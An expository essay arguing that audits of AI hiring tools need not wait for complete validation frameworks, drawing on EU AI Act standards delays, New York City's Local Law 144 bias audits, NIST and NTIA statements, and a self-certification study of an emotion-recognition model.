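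This test depends on three conditions that the hiring tool lacks. A bank learns the next day whether each forecast was right, but an employer never sees most rejected applicants at work. Everyone agrees on how to count a loss in euros, while experts can disagree about who is suitable for a job. Regulators set the banks' thresholds and penalties, whereas the tool's provider sets its own. Some AI systems are closer to the bank's position. For example, a shop that uses AI to forecast next week's sales will soon have the results, so it could adopt a similar test now.

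An employer can create part of the first condition by interviewing 100 randomly chosen applicants from those its tool rejects each quarter, without telling the interviewers what the tool recommended. With the error rates in the earlier example, the interviewers should find about five suitable people. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but if they found 15, the employer would have good reason to stop using the tool until someone had retested it.

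## Whether audits must wait for complete validation frameworks

The hiring tool, like most AI systems, has no equivalent of the banks' rules. An auditor can still complete an audit of it, before or during deployment, without a complete validation framework. Missing criteria can stop the auditor from approving the tool as a whole, but not from reaching many narrower findings or failing the tool.

### What officials have said

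Officials often call AI testing methods immature. That is a much weaker claim than saying audits must wait, and most of the officials who made it wanted more testing.

In March 2023 Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told a panel that there are "major technical challenges" in measuring whether AI works fairly for everybody. According to Nextgov's *Creating Responsible AI Presents 'Major Technical Challenges,' NIST Official Says*, Tabassi also stressed the importance of "the right verification and validation" before companies release a product. This advice to developers doesn't imply that nobody can audit a product already on sale.

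In March 2024 the US agency NTIA reported that commenters in its consultation disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria for every aspect of a system. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) calls the shortage of agreed standards a barrier that makes audits less useful. The agency nevertheless recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems wherever regulators have the power to require them. Its head, Alan Davidson, wanted the federal government to set auditing standards (*NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems*, Communications Daily, 2024, under the headline "Get Started Soon").

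The UK government came closer to recommending a wait, but for certifying audit methods rather than for auditing itself. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) concluded that the market was not mature enough for such certification, partly because certificates could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The roadmap also describes auditing as "relatively mature" compared with other ways of checking AI, and suggests starting with auditors when certifying professionals.

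In March, NIST (2026) called monitoring AI after deployment necessary but described validated methods for it as "nascent". In August, Taylor, by then a former official, wrote that the capacity to check AI systems isn't keeping up with AI capabilities, and called for public, standardised testing tools. Neither said that auditors must wait for a complete framework.

### The argument step by step

The argument for waiting has four steps:

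1. To reach a finding on a requirement, an auditor needs a criterion and a valid measure.
2. For some requirements, at least one of these is missing.
3. An auditor therefore can't reach a finding on those requirements.
4. Nobody can therefore complete an audit.

The first two steps are right. For example, there is no agreed limit on how many wrong recommendations a recruiter may miss.

The third step is right when the measure is missing, because the auditor has no result to judge. It is only partly right when the threshold is missing. Suppose experts disagree about what share of suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject, but all put the limit between 5% and 25%. Every expert would pass a tool that rejects 3% and fail one that rejects 40%. Their disagreement matters for a tool that rejects 19%, but the auditor can still report that recruiters working alone reject 25%, since a comparison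 doesn't need a threshold.

The fourth step follows only if auditors must decide whether the system meets every requirement that applies to it. Most audits have a narrower scope. An auditor who checks whether the recruiter opened at least 95% of rejected applications in March can complete the audit even if questions about automation bias remain open.

Someone could reply that only an audit against the whole AI Act is worth having. But even with that scope, it is easier to fail a system than to pass it. Write *r₁* to *rₙ* for the requirements. The system conforms only if it meets all of them:

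*conforms = r₁ and r₂ and … and rₙ.*

An auditor who can't tell whether the tool meets *r₂* can't pass it, but can still find that it doesn't conform if it clearly fails *r₁*. For example, a hiring tool that nobody can stop fails the Act's oversight requirement even though there is no agreed test for automation bias.

The argument is therefore strongest for well-prepared providers. They will have fixed everything an auditor can easily check, so the verdict on their tools will depend on the requirements that nobody knows how to test.

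Where standards are incomplete, an auditor can sometimes test the provider's own claims instead. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) notes that checking a claim suits a yes-or-no finding, and that consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. If the provider advertises that its tool rejects fewer than 10% of suitable applicants and the auditor measures 19%, the claim is false. But a cautious provider will claim very little. NTIA also expects auditors who work before standards are complete to earn trust through the criteria and methods they choose, so they need to publish both.

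### Full, partial and qualified findings

A full finding answers the auditor's whole question. A partial finding answers part of it and identifies the parts left unanswered. A qualified finding depends on a stated condition, which a reader may reject. Financial auditors similarly give a "qualified opinion" when they approve a company's accounts with a stated exception.

Suppose the employer asks whether the hiring tool meets the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Depending on the evidence, the auditor might write any of these:

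| Finding | What the auditor might write | What the employer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "No. Recruiters can't override the tool's rejections." | The tool fails the requirement |
| Partial | "Recruiters can override and stop the tool. We reached no finding on automation bias, because we had no valid measure of it." | The two functions work |
| Qualified | "Yes, if catching 30% of wrong recommendations is enough. The provider chose that figure." | The measured catch rate, but not the verdict, unless the employer accepts the figure |

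A missing measure usually leads to a partial finding, and a missing threshold to a qualified one. The auditor should settle the scope before testing. Otherwise, an auditor who can't test for automation bias could drop it from the scope afterwards and present a partial finding as a full one.

The provider's declaration of conformity, by contrast, must cover all applicable requirements, including those with no agreed test. That is why late standards became a political problem in the EU.

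### How the EU acted on a related argument

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law that would make the start of the duties for high-risk systems depend on the availability of standards and common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission writes itself. According to Leaseurope, a transition period would have begun once these were in place, and the duties would have applied to uses such as credit scoring by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July,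 six days before the duties would have started to apply.

The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the regulation doesn't suspend duties that already applied, such as the bans on certain uses of AI.

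In the regulation's recitals, European Union legislators gave late standards as only one reason for the delay. Other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were also late. Starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than the legislators thought justified, and they wanted to reduce the risk that countries would interpret the same requirements differently.

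This argument is about cost and consistency. The legislators didn't claim that assessment is impossible without standards, and their fixed dates suggest they don't believe it is, because the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Better standards alone wouldn't have solved the problem, since some countries lacked an enforcement authority.

The most obvious objection to the delay is that employers keep using the tools in the meantime. In the earlier example, the tool recommends rejecting 380 suitable applicants a month, or 6,080 over 16 months at one employer. An assessment wouldn't have prevented all of those recommendations, but it might have led the provider to fix how the tool treats career gaps.

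A less obvious objection to the delay is that it gives providers 16 more months to put exempt systems on sale. If a provider lawfully sells at least one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A provider could therefore release a tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid improving a tool, because a large enough improvement would bring it under the rules.

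The companies that dominate the drafting groups have now seen that late standards can postpone their duties, which gives them an incentive to delay future standards. This doesn't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose.

The delay on its own seems defensible. Without it, small providers would have had to pay for legal advice on vague requirements, and authorities in two countries could have reached opposite verdicts on the same tool. The exemption for existing systems is harder to defend, because late standards are no reason to exempt a tool once those standards are in place.

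### What the law allows without harmonised standards

A provider can choose how to show that its tool meets the AI Act. For face identification systems, the Act requires an outside assessment when harmonised standards are missing, so legislators evidently expected assessors to reach conclusions without those standards.

Under Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also write common specifications if the standards bodies miss the deadline or deliver standards that don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. A provider that uses another method has to justify it as at least equivalent.

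The missed deadlines satisfy one of the conditions. Another is that the Commission has not referenced a harmonised standard for the requirement and doesn't expect to within a reasonable time. Whether this second condition is met is debatable for human oversight, since a draft standard exists, and easier to argue for accuracy, which has no public draft yet. Legislators have asked the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

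A specification that officials write quickly might have many of the faults of a rushed standard. But even a short specification could set how many cases an oversight test needs and who may choose them. That would remove some of the disagreement between auditors, though it would leave open how many missed errors are acceptable.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires audits under a very thin standard. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

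The test covers sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor compares groups' selection rates using the ratio described earlier. The law sets no minimum for the ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.3 and still comply.

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This measure may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 400 applicants, and 300 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

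*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken New York City's law on AI in hiring, because employers decide whether it covers their tools. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), many employers say their tools fall outside this definition because people still take part in the decision. An employer could therefore cite a recruiter who confirms every rejection as a reason not to audit the tool.

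For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two unless someone had saved the old one.

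Many audits lacked demographic data, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 88 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.88. It also selects 30 of 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.79, just below the common threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data and found that the audited tools could often fall below that threshold. In the smaller set of reports that Wright and colleagues studied, 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8. That figure is probably also too favourable because employers with bad results had more reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

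State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli later audited the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

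A better measure would have fixed the problem with median scores, and a threshold would have made it possible for tools to fail the audit. Neither would have made employers publish audits or helped the department find those who didn't. The city's experience is therefore good evidence against thin standards with weak enforcement, but it does little to show that audits should wait for a complete framework.

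### A self-certification without harmonised standards

Developers can learn something from an assessment that has no legal force. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was based on part of an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film according to the visitor's expression. The researchers took their criteria from a catalogue, similar to a detailed questionnaire, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They assessed two of its six subjects, reliability and fairness.

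The researchers first rebuilt the original model, because its developers no longer maintained it. The rebuilt version recognised four emotions with about 54% accuracy, but testing revealed that its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%, when a model with no idea would give each emotion 25%. They also measured the spread of its answers with entropy, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to emotion *i*:

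*H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ.*

With four emotions, the largest possible value is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's value was 1.38, so it barely favoured any emotion over the others. The documents reported accuracy but didn't show this.

The researchers then added training images, labelled them by sex, race and age group, and built a larger model. It reached 68.2% accuracy, above their minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects.

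The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. The higher confidence is also a mixed result. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, the model is now about ten percentage points more confident than it should be.

The fairness verdict is less well supported, since accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 or over and more than 68% for younger people. The researchers left this gap because they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the gap would need fixing before certification for other uses. An outside auditor might have failed the model or passed it only for use in the installation, but should not have called its fairness satisfactory without that restriction.

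Autischer and colleagues don't claim that the system complies with the AI Act. They note that the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and their assessment left out four subjects, including human autonomy and control. This is one small case in which the developers assessed their own work, but it shows that an incomplete assessment can find a serious fault and lead to a repair.

### The costs of starting early and of waiting

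The best reason to wait is that people mistake partial audits for full approval. When New York's law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law doesn't require. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without accepted standards, the word "audit" doesn't convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the result provides. A provider can exploit this by choosing weak criteria and advertising the result, which critics call audit-washing.

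An early measure, such as a ratio of selection rates, may also persist because auditors who have built their services around it have a reason to defend it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a permanent board to keep auditing methods and standards up to date, partly to prevent audits from becoming "safety washing". Such a board would be useful, but audits don't need to wait for it.

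Clear reports would help with the first problem. One group told NTIA that reports should follow a consistent format and state the criteria, the level of assurance and any limitations. That is enough for a careful buyer, but a rejected applicant may see only the words "independently audited" on the employer's website. The audit contract should therefore also forbid the provider and the employer from advertising the audit without listing the requirements on which the auditor reached no finding.

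The harm from waiting is easier to overlook because no audit report documents it. An employer that cancels its audit will usually keep using the tool while knowing less about it than it would have learned from a partial audit, and applicants will bear most of the risk.

Waiting for a complete framework might also mean waiting forever. NIST proposed a draft standard on testing AI that would not prescribe particular methods, because the methods were changing too quickly. A framework that is complete for today's hiring tools may not be complete for next year's. Anyone who wants audits to wait should therefore specify which missing parts matter and what would count as having them.

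Standards also develop through practice. NIST has tested facial recognition programs since 2002, and its published results showed that the accuracy of many programs differed by race and gender. Britain first required company audits more than a century before its accountants set up a national committee on accounting standards in 1970. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that pairs testers with organisations that use generative AI, so that their work can inform later norms. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) says that mandatory evaluations encourage people to develop stronger ones.

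Practice can also produce bad standards, such as New York's median-score measure. But researchers found its faults by reading the audits employers published. Gerchick and colleagues drew ten recommendations for future laws from those audits, including a central archive and a standard format.
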